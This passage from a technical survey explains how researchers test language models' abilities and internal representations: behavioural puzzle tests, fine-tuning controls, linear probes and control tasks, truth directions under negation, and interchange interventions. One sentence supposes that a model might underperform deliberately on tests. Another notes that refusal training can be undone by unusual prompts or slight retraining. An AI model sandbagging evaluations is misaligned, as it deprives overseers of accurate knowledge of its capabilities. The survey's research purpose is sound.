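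The same scores separated two Othello models that earlier tests had rated about equal. The model trained on synthetic games scored well, while the one trained on championship games scored poorly and failed immediately when the researchers forced unexpected moves. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about the seating order of three people, but its compression score was only 0.21.

### Orbits and forces

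If a model has learned the states behind its training data, it should use them when it generalises from a few examples of a new task. In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with planetary motion. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that the predictions explain all the variation.

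Newton's laws determine these orbits, and they also give the force between a planet and its sun:

F = G·m₁·m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The researchers trained the model further to predict forces, using 1 per cent of the true values for our solar system, but its predictions were poor. They then trained it on forces in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

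The comparison favours the second model, because very little about a planet's own mass can be inferred from its orbit. A heavy and a light planet can follow almost the same path around a sun although the forces on them differ. In principle, a planet's mass can be inferred from how far it pulls its sun, but Jupiter moves our Sun by only about 0.005 of the distance between Earth and Sun, and the transformer received positions in steps of about 0.014 of that distance. The missing masses cannot explain everything, though, because the positions give the distance, and a model that used Newton's law would at least have predicted weaker forces farther out.

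Vafa and colleagues took a model trained to predict the next move in Othello and trained it further to output the board after a sequence of moves. The boards it produced were often wrong, but they often allowed the same legal moves as the true boards. The model had apparently recovered as much of the board as it needed for its original task.

### Conditions that hide an ability

A wrong answer often has an ordinary cause. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and scoring software that misreads the answer. It counts a single failure as an observation and looks for stable patterns across groups of similar questions before making a diagnosis.

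The tokeniser can combine the symbols a task depends on into larger units. If it groups digits in threes, the model receives 11000 as 110 and 00, and must have learned in training how many 1s each unit contains. Putting spaces between the bits may remove this difficulty. The model may also lack working space if the prompt doesn't let it write intermediate steps. Sato obtained GPT-5.2's error on 11000 with one fixed prompt, so the error doesn't show whether the same weights would succeed with spaces or written steps.

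Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, sampling or further training to bring out what a model can do. Sampling more often can by itself change whether a model appears able to solve a problem. If a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts, it has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Repeated sampling is useful when a program can check the answers, but otherwise the user cannot tell which attempt is right. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore distinguishes problems that a model has practically no chance of solving from those it solves with at least a stated probability. Many problems lie in between, so claims about them have to include the number of attempts.

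A model might also underperform deliberately, in which case its failures would be weak evidence of inability.

### What fine-tuning reveals and what it adds

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes a model's weights, so Harding and Sharadin regard the result as a new model. They still accept its success as indirect evidence about the earlier model if the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training.

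Researchers can strengthen this evidence with a control experiment, training an untrained network of the same architecture on the same fine-tuning examples. If it does as well as the pretrained network, the examples were enough to teach the task. If only the pretrained network succeeds, its earlier training contributed something, though not necessarily the complete rule.

The 2025 experiments of Vafa and colleagues included this control. In one task, a walker on a line of five positions moves left, moves right or stays put. The researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned networks on a few sequences of moves with these labels, and measured how often the networks gave the same label to two sequences that end at the same position. Pretraining raised this rate from 0.46 to 0.78 for LSTMs, so it had evidently taught them something about the walker's position. It did not help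 transformers on the same test in Othello, where the states are boards and the rate was 0.71 without pretraining and 0.70 with it.

A few fine-tuning examples that show only how to format the answer are very unlikely to teach PARITY, so success after them suggests that the model already had the rule. If the model was instead fine-tuned on thousands of examples with the running parity written out, they may well have taught it the rule. For cases in between, researchers can plot accuracy against the number of examples and test the model on strings longer than those used for fine-tuning.

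Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the successful ones more likely, raises the same issue. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* examines whether it adds skills or only makes existing ones more reliable. These two effects can look alike in tasks with many steps. If a model gets each of ten steps right half the time, it solves the whole task in 0.1 per cent of attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90 per cent, it solves the task in 35 per cent of attempts. The model appears to have gained a new skill, even though it could already perform every step.

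Training can also hide an ability. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly reduces how often it tries to fulfil them. Unusual prompts or a little more training can bring the behaviour back, which suggests the ability was still there.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A dispute about puzzles shows how hard it can be to interpret failures. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, on puzzles that could be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves.

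The researchers tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 samples per model at each level of difficulty. Models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to about zero. Near this point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) left. When the prompt included the solution algorithm, the models still failed at about the same number of disks as without it. The researchers concluded that current reasoning models may face fundamental barriers.

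*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. One objection concerns River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river under restrictions on who may be together. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, no solution exists, but the first version of the Apple study counted these cases as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made the same objection and repeated the test using only solvable cases.

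Another objection is that models may run out of room or stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Under the conditional definition, this is not an attempt at a complete list. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the list for 13 disks no longer fits within the 64,000-token limit. The table also shows how often a model would finish without an error if each move independently had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong.

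| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of no error at 1% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically 0 |

The output limit therefore cannot explain failures at 8 or 9 disks. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models ended their answers early. In their revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They also noted that with 8 disks the first wrong move typically comes around move 40 of 255. Shortening the answer does not explain an illegal move at that point. Most models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11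 moves.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, though with too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the models could write down the algorithm. But the program is a textbook example that works for any number of disks, so a model can reproduce it from memory without carrying out a single move. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to measure whether a model can carry out the steps itself, which is a separate ability from writing the program.

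The sharp drop in accuracy need not mean a sudden loss of ability. As the table shows, a constant error rate of 1 per cent per move lowers success from 28 per cent at 7 disks to below 1 per cent at 9. But a constant rate doesn't fit all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks. If its accuracy there was 96 per cent, the same error rate per move would give 71 per cent accuracy at 8 disks, where almost all the solutions in its reasoning were wrong. Its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzles grew.

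To test whether random sampling of the output causes the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable symbol. The model then failed at 8 disks, whereas with sampling it solved 18 per cent of the puzzles at that size. This rules out sampling as the main cause, but small errors in the network's calculations can accumulate even without sampling.

### Puzzle tests in 2026

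*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) varies the length of the answer while keeping the size of the puzzle fixed. The model must give the first c moves of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 10 disks, which are labelled randomly so that it can't use a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, and the curve fitted a statistical model in which small random errors accumulate. This supports the view that the models have a method but make mistakes in carrying it out, although other causes could produce a similar curve.

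*LEAD* (2026) supplies the optimal strategy in the prompt and tests the model in two ways. In one, the model works through many moves in one long text. In the other, it receives only the current position and has to give one move and the resulting position. If a model succeeds at single moves but fails in the long text, it can apply the rule but has trouble keeping track of a long history. In the single-move version, however, a surrounding program keeps the record, so success on the whole puzzle depends on both the model and the program.

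Newer models still have this problem. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle, and again reports a sharp collapse in performance when solutions become too long. The length at which this happens depends on the model, so these results do not show where, or whether, later models fail at lengths that matter in practice.

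The puzzle tests are good evidence that several models could not reliably carry out long sequences of moves in a single text without tools. They give little reason to think the models lacked the algorithm, and they don't establish a limit on reasoning models in general.

### What to report

A report that a model has an ability should include:

- the exact version of the model, the prompt, the method of sampling, and any tools or written steps it could use;
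- the domain and the way the tester drew the inputs, with the bound on the error rate, for example "no errors on 1,000 random strings of 20 bits, so an error rate below 0.3 per cent on such strings";
- the rival rules considered, and the score on inputs where they give different answers;
- any reason to suspect that the model saw the test items in training;
- the number of outputs left out of the score, and why.

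A report that a model failed needs the same details about the model and its conditions, and in addition:

- a check that every item has a solution and that a complete answer fits within the output limit;
- the prompts, numbers of attempts and kinds of fine-tuning that the tester tried, including the one that worked best;
- separate counts of wrong answers, refusals, answers that broke off, and answers that the scoring software could not read;
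- the position of the first error in tasks with many steps;
- the highest success rate that the results leave plausible, which for 0 successes in 25 attempts is 11 per cent.

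## Decoding a structure from a model's activations

Researchers with access to a model's activations can go beyond behavioural tests and check whether the activations contain the intermediate variables that a rule needs. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to compile a long catalogue of the information that activations contain, but it is harder to determine what such findings prove.

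### Training a linear probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how well probes recover parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018 built from LSTMs. Training a linear probe takes four steps:

1. Run the model on many sentences and store the activations h at each word. The model's own weights stay fixed. In ELMo, h is a list of 1,024 numbers.
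2. Label each word with the property of interest. Hewitt and Liang used English newspaper text that linguists had already annotated with 45 tags, such as "singular noun" and "past-tense verb".
3. Adjust a matrix W and a list b until softmax(Wh + b) gives the right tags high probabilities. Each row of W computes one weighted sum of the activations, and softmax turns the 45 sums into 45 probabilities. For ELMo, this means training 45 × 1,024 + 45 = 46,125 numbers.
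4. Measure the accuracy on sentences that played no part in step 3.

The last step is essential because a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, if there are fewer training examples than activations.

The linear probe on ELMo's first layer predicted part-of-speech tags with 97.2 per cent accuracy, so weighted sums of the activations are enough to recover the tag of almost every word in text of this kind. This doesn't show that ELMo computed the tags, because the word alone is often enough to predict the tag ("the" is nearly always an article). It also doesn't show that ELMo's later layers use the tags, since the probe is not part of ELMo.

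The two-bit network for PARITY shows why a linear probe can still be informative. A linear probe on the raw bits must fail, by Minsky and Papert's theorem. But h₁ − h₂ is 1 for the odd inputs and 0 for the even ones, so a linear probe on the inner units classifies all four inputs correctly. The first layer has put parity into a form that a weighted sum can recover. A probe with its own inner layer could learn the whole two-bit network and so classify all four inputs correctly from the raw bits, which means its success on the inner units would not be evidence about what they represent.

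### Control tasks and selectivity

To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random tag and used it for every occurrence of the word, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. The random tags ignore grammar, so the probe has to identify each word from its activations and memorise its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on this control task.

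| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One inner layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One inner layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 inner units is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but it can memorise almost any assignment of tags to words, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, lowered its selectivity slightly, to 4.1. On a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the same kind of probe scored 92.3 per cent on the real structure and 93.0 per cent on a random one.

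The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The larger one often tagged "Systems" in company names like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined two cues, the final -s and the fact that the word is part of a name, into a distinction that ELMo itself did not represent.

However, a high score on random tags comes partly from the activations, because they contain the identity of each word, which is exactly what the control task requires. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used prompts to the language model itself in place of a separate classifier. It reports 74.48 per cent on random tags, although its other results suggested that this method learns little by itself. Control tasks are still used, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

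### Untrained networks and other baselines

Another control is to run the same probe on a network that has learned nothing. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and fed them into an LSTM with random weights:

| Activations | Accuracy of linear probe | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM on trained word vectors | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 |

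The random LSTM does so well because the word vectors already contain most of the answer, and random mixing adds some information about neighbouring words without erasing the word itself. Training improved the second layer's accuracy by only 0.3 points, but its selectivity by 10.8 points. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the second layer depends less on recognising individual words and more on something ELMo learned from context.

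*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the activations are equivalent controls if the control is truly random. An untrained network doesn't meet this condition because its activations still depend on the input, so it is worth running both the random-label control and the untrained-network control.

Some baselines from 2026 leave the model unchanged and weaken the tool used to analyze it. A sparse autoencoder learns directions in the activations without labels, so that a sum of a few directions reproduces each activation. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept these directions close to their random starting values. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that such autoencoders score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A high score on those evaluations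 is therefore little evidence that an autoencoder has found directions the model uses.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe with two reference points. The floor is the best score that simple features of the input allow, and the ceiling is the best score that the whole input allows. The probe's result is then the share of the gap that it recovers:

share = (probe − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

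Garg tested this on transformers that combine the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. To weight the studies correctly, the model has to infer how much the true effect varies between them, which the input doesn't state. The probe's target was the logarithm of the studies' total weight. On familiar data, the probe's R² was 0.64, with a floor of 0.01 and a ceiling of 0.82, so it recovered 78 per cent of the gap between floor and ceiling. On noisier data, the R² fell to 0.40, but the floor was 0.09 and the ceiling was 0.47, so the probe recovered 82 per cent of the gap. The R² fell because the noisier data contained less information about the target, not because the model represented it worse.

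The models' own estimates got worse, even allowing for the noise. Their error rose from within 3 per cent of an ideal estimator's error to more than double it. The activations apparently still contained information that the models no longer used well.

Garg also recomputed four well-known results from language models, on geography, the Othello board, truth and user demographics, against a baseline that uses only the text. Some of the claims hold up, but the text itself largely explains others.

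### The argument from information theory

Better baselines do not remove a more basic objection, which Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put in mathematical form. Let T be the property, S the sentence and R the activations. The information that R carries about T, measured in bits, is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T at the start and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for somebody who knows R. The model computes R from S, and computation can lose information about T but cannot create any, so

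I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

If no two sentences produce the same activations, the sentence can in principle be recovered from its activations, so they contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence itself. The proof doesn't depend on training, so this is true even of a network with random weights. In the PARITY example, the raw bits and the inner units each determine the parity completely, and differ only in how easy it is to extract.

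The argument assumes unlimited precision. A list of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds at most 65,536 bits. That is enough for about 3,900 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, so a single position cannot store every longer text. This limit does not affect the short sentences used in most probing experiments.

A probe's average value of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label, is never below the conditional entropy H(T | R). Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information that R contains about T. The best probe available, however complex, gives the closest estimate, so Pimentel and colleagues reject selectivity. They also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, even though knowing a language includes memorising words.

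Their own measurements show that context adds little on some tasks. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which assigns each word the same vector in every sentence. The table gives the uncertainty in bits.

| Task | At the start | With the fastText vector | With BERT's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Grammatical relations, English | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
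| Parts of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

In English, the word vector removes 89 per cent of the uncertainty about a word's part of speech, and BERT's activations remove 94 per cent. In Turkish, BERT's activations seem to contain less information than the word alone. That is impossible if the activations identify the word, so the probe must have failed to extract some of the information. The attempt to measure only information therefore also measured, in part, how easy it was to extract. Pimentel and colleagues draw a similar lesson and recommend studying ease of extraction directly, though they do not define it.

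### Measuring ease of extraction

A simple reply is to limit what the probe can compute and state that limit in the claim. A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of the activations can recover the property. This is a reasonable test because the network's next layer also starts by taking weighted sums of the activations, so it could recover the same property with little further computation.

Another reply is to allow complex probes but charge for their complexity. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, do this by imagining a sender who knows the activations and the labels, and a receiver who knows only the activations. The sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible:

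1. The sender transmits the first 0.1 per cent of the labels without compression, which takes log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender encodes the next block of labels with the probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with larger and larger blocks until all the labels have arrived.

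The total is the description length. It is short if the probe can learn the labels from few examples, as it can when the activations arrange them in a simple way. Random tags take many examples to learn, so they cost more even when the final accuracy is high. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison of real and random tags on ELMo, using a probe with two inner layers:

| Activations | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags (kilobits) | Length, random tags (kilobits) |
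|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet describing the random tags takes nearly twice as many bits. Accuracy misleadingly ranked the random tags above the real ones in eight of ten versions of the probe, while description length never did.

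The measure also separates trained from untrained networks better than accuracy does. In a second experiment on parts of speech, the first layer of a trained ELMo scored 97.8 per cent and a version with random layers scored 95.7 per cent, but the code for the random version was 53 per cent longer. The difference is not always so clear. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the code for the second layer was 55 kilobits long for the trained network and 65 for the random one. Another code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, reversed the order, with 56.8 kilobits for the trained network and 54.3 for the random one.

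Voita and Titov accept that activations add no information to the input, and measure how hard it is for a probe to extract the information. The result depends on the type of probe and how it is trained. There is no natural threshold for counting a property as represented, so the measure is most useful for comparing layers, networks or sets of labels.

### Truth and negation

Part of speech depends mostly on single words. Negation is a better test of whether a model represents a logical form, because it reverses the truth of a whole statement. Take statements about cities and countries:

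| Statement | City is in the country? | Contains "not"? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | no | yes |
| Paris is in Japan. | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in France. | yes | yes | no |
| Paris is not in Japan. | no | yes | yes |

The statement is true if exactly one of the two middle columns contains "yes", so its truth is the PARITY of two bits. If a model's activations held only these two facts, each along its own direction, no linear probe could classify all four statements correctly. A linear probe that succeeds on both kinds of statement therefore shows that the model has combined the two facts.

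A probe trained only on statements without "not", such as "Paris is in France", cannot show that a model represents truth, because such a statement is true exactly when the city is in the country, and the probe could be detecting either. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to separate true from false statements using a language model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2024 that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements. Also in 2024, Marks and Tegmark reported linear directions in activation space that separated true from false statements and transferred across topics and sentence structures.

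Bürger and colleagues, also in 2024, explained the failure with two directions. Let τ be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let p be +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The part of the activations that depends on truth is then roughly

τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction whose meaning flips under negation. In the example, τ·p is +1 exactly when the city is in the country. In affirmative statements p is always +1, so a probe sees only the sum t_G + t_P. Suppose the two directions are at right angles and the probe points along their sum. The gap between its scores for true and false statements is then

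2(|t_G|² + |t_P|²) for affirmative statements, and

2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) for negated ones.

If t_P is the longer of the two, the second gap is negative, and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this inversion in some layers of Meta's 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfect inversion. Probes trained on affirmative statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but their AUROC on negated statements was about 0 in layers 4 to 10. At layer 7, t_P explained 38 per cent of the truth-related variation and t_G only about 10 per cent, so the formula predicts the inversion. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied,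 each explained about 33 per cent. In the middle layers, t_G explained more than t_P, and the probes transferred well to negated statements.

Truth probes fail on negation in some reports and succeed in others. Both results can be correct if they come from different layers, and they may also come from different models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success depends more on the language model than on the type of probe, and tests this on Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. But it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which includes probes barely better than chance.

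Truth probes that handle negation still do not capture truth in general. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements that count over two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." Its AUROC was 0.57 on lists of five cities, whereas a probe trained on such lists reached 0.82. A probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. When the researchers asked the model whether a simple factual statement was correct, the best probe direction was almost at right angles to the one they had found without the question. They read only the last position of each text and tested models of up to 9 billion weights, so other positions or larger models may give different results.

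A model's activations can also encode whether a statement is true even when its answers don't reflect this. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. For negated statements about geography, probes perfectly separated true from false in the base models of OLMo 2 and Apertus, two open language models. OLMo 2's own answers followed the truth weakly (d′ = 0.80), and Apertus's tended to be the wrong way round (d′ = −0.88). Here d′ is the average score of true statements minus that of false ones, divided by the spread of the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d′ of 0.80 means that a random true statement outranks a random false one 71 per cent of the time.

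The wrong answers may have followed a direction that ignores "not". A probe trained on simple statements in the same base models also put the negated ones in the wrong order, with d′ = −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. Fine-tuning raised these values to 0.69 and 3.05. *Represented but misread* does not test whether the answers followed this direction statement by statement. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 judged the negated statements perfectly, so not all base models have this problem.

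### Six levels of claim

These results support claims of different strength, although people often describe them all as showing that a model "represents" something. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels, and the table applies their scale to the probing results above.

| Level | Claim | Probing results |
|---|---|---|
| L1: representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a stated predictor that does not use the activations. | BERT's activations meet this for English parts of speech, with fastText as the comparison. The Turkish measurement does not. |
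| L2: accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind recovers the feature within a stated error. | ELMo's parts of speech, with a linear probe. The truth of simple negated statements in several language models. Selectivity and description length help to judge how much of the work the probe did. |
| L3: identification | The method recovers the feature's own direction, apart from its sign and scale. | A truth probe trained on affirmative statements fails here, because it mixes two directions. |
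| L4: functional substitution | The model behaves the same if a reconstruction from the features replaces its activations. | No probe score tests this. |
| L5: causal deployment | Changing the feature changes the behaviour through the claimed pathway. | No probe score tests this. The answers of OLMo 2 and Apertus show that L2 does not guarantee it. |
| L6: mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation correctly predicts the effects of changes that nobody used to construct it. | No probe score tests this. |

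Meeting a higher level does not imply meeting the lower ones. A decoder may recover a feature's value even though many different directions would fit the data equally well, which establishes L2 but not L3. A reconstruction that preserves the model's behaviour without reproducing its computation establishes L4 but not L6.

Claiming that a model has a rule in the strong sense requires both L2 and L5 for the rule's intermediate variables, but a probe can support only L2.

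### Minimum checks for a probing claim

- Name the type of probe, the layer, the position in the text and the prompt. If these were chosen because they gave the best score, measure the final score on fresh data.
- Report the score of a predictor that sees only simple features of the input, such as the word without its sentence.
- Run the same probe on an untrained network of the same architecture, and say whether it keeps the trained word vectors.
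- Run the probe on random labels, or report the description length. For properties of words, also give the accuracy on words absent from the probe's training data, whose labels it cannot have memorised.
- Test inputs on which the property and its likely substitutes differ, such as negated statements for truth. Report an AUROC near 0 separately from one near 0.5, because a reliable inversion means that the probe has found a related property.
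- Claim only that the property is decodable, unless an intervention has shown that the model uses it.

### What a failed probe can show

A linear probe can fail although the property is there. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a single number stores two features, f₁ and f₂, each of which is 1 with a small probability q and otherwise 0:

h = f₁ − f₂

The best linear probe for either feature has an R² of exactly ½, however rare the features are. But a decoder that estimates f₁ as max(0, h) and f₂ as max(0, −h) is wrong only when both features are present. For q = 0.05, its R² is about 0.95. So when a linear probe fails to decode a feature, a nonlinear decoder may still recover it.

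In the same example, h is 0 both when the two features are present and when neither is, so no decoder can tell these cases apart. Similarly, the inner units of the two-bit PARITY network have the same values for 01 and 10, so they do not contain the position of the 1. If two inputs differ in a property but produce identical activations, those activations do not determine the property. The model may still hold it at another layer or position.

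Exact matches of this kind are rare in large models, so most failures give weaker evidence. A failed probe shows only that one type of probe, trained on a given amount of data, did not recover the property from one place in the model. The result is more convincing if the same probe, with the same amount of data, succeeds on another layer or on a property of similar difficulty, since this rules out a general fault in the method. The researcher also has to check that the input determines the property. In Garg's noisy data, no method could have scored above 0.47, even with the full input.

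## Changing activations to see whether the model uses the structure

A probe can recover information that has no effect on the model's output. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as the rule predicts.

The standard example is the hierarchical equality task: given four symbols a, b, c and d, decide whether (a = b) = (c = d). The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. David Premack introduced a version in 1983, and psychologists have used it to test abstract reasoning in infants and animals. The obvious algorithm compares a with b, then c with d, and then compares the two results. A circuit adapted from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, solves the task differently:

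u₁ = 1 if a = b, otherwise 0

u₂ = 1 if (a = b) = (c = d), otherwise 0

output = u₂

The circuit computes u₂ directly from the four symbols, for instance with a lookup table. A probe on u₁ recovers "a = b" perfectly, but nothing in the circuit uses u₁, so changing it never changes the output.

### Three criteria for representation

In 2023, Harding proposed criteria for saying that part of a network represents a property. Geiger and colleagues summarise them as follows:

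- **Information:** the part carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the part can be wrong about the property.

In the circuit above, u₁ meets the information criterion but fails the use criterion. Interventions test for use.

Misrepresentation is harder to establish. Suppose a network enters the same state for the letter O and the digit 0 as it does for matching symbols, and therefore answers wrongly. The state could be described as misrepresenting the pair as equal, which seems natural and would explain the wrong answer. It could also be described as representing "equal, or O and 0", in which case it is never wrong. Kripke's quus raises the same difficulty. An intervention alone cannot decide between the two descriptions. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler one may predict the network's behaviour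 better, or that a larger system may treat the answer as an error and correct it.

### An interchange intervention step by step

The next network, also adapted from Geiger and colleagues, follows the obvious algorithm. Each symbol is 0 or 1.

h₁ = max(0, a − b) and h₂ = max(0, b − a)

h₃ = max(0, c − d) and h₄ = max(0, d − c)

y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)), where p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄

The answer is "yes" if y = 0. The sum p is 0 if a = b and 1 otherwise, so one might suppose that h₁ and h₂ together hold "a = b". An interchange intervention tests this:

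1. Run the network on a base input, 1101. The activations h₁ to h₄ are 0, 0, 0, 1, so y = 0.01 and the answer is "no".
2. Run it on a source input, 1000. The activations are 1, 0, 0, 0, and the answer is again "no".
3. Return to the base input, but replace h₁ and h₂ with their values from the source. The activations become 1, 0, 0, 1, so p = q = 1, y = 0 and the answer is "yes".
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. On the base input, "a = b" is true and "c = d" is false. On the source input, "a = b" is false. After the replacement both are false, so the algorithm also answers "yes".

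Both inputs lead to "no" on their own, so the swapped activations did not simply carry over the source's answer.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. The four bits give 256 pairs, and for 128 of them the swap changes the algorithm's output.

| Swapped part | IIA on all 256 pairs | IIA where the answer should change |
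|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | 100% | 100% |
| h₁ alone | 69% | 50% |
| u₁ in the earlier circuit | 50% | 0% |

Swapping u₁ has no effect, but it still scores 50 per cent because the answer should stay the same for half the pairs. An IIA therefore means little unless it is compared with this baseline.

If swapping each of the algorithm's variables, alone and in combination, has the predicted effects, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. It predicts these effects correctly while leaving out the network's details.

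### Learning where to swap

In trained networks, a variable rarely has its own units. Suppose two activations hold the variables s and t as s + t and s − t. For a base input with s = 1 and t = 0, the activations are 1 and 1. For a source input with s = 0 and t = 1, they are 1 and −1. Replacing only the base's t with the source's should give 2 and 0, but copying the source's first activation into the base changes nothing, and copying the second changes both variables. To replace only t, one can convert the activations to half their sum and half their difference, which are s and t, then replace t and convert back.

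Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and others published in 2024, learns such a conversion:

1. Choose a layer and the number of coordinates that should hold the variable.
2. Multiply the activations by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the space without stretching it.
3. Swap the chosen coordinates between base and source, reverse the multiplication, and run the rest of the network.
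4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust the matrix by gradient descent. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Measure the IIA on pairs that played no part in step 4.

In a network trained on hierarchical equality, the algorithm's variables could not be matched to groups of whole units, but distributed alignment search (DAS) matched them after rotating the activations with a learned matrix. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because the network itself has to produce the output the algorithm predicts when its activations are changed. But DAS trains the matrix to produce those outputs, so it is unclear how much of the success comes from the matrix.

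### Othello-GPT

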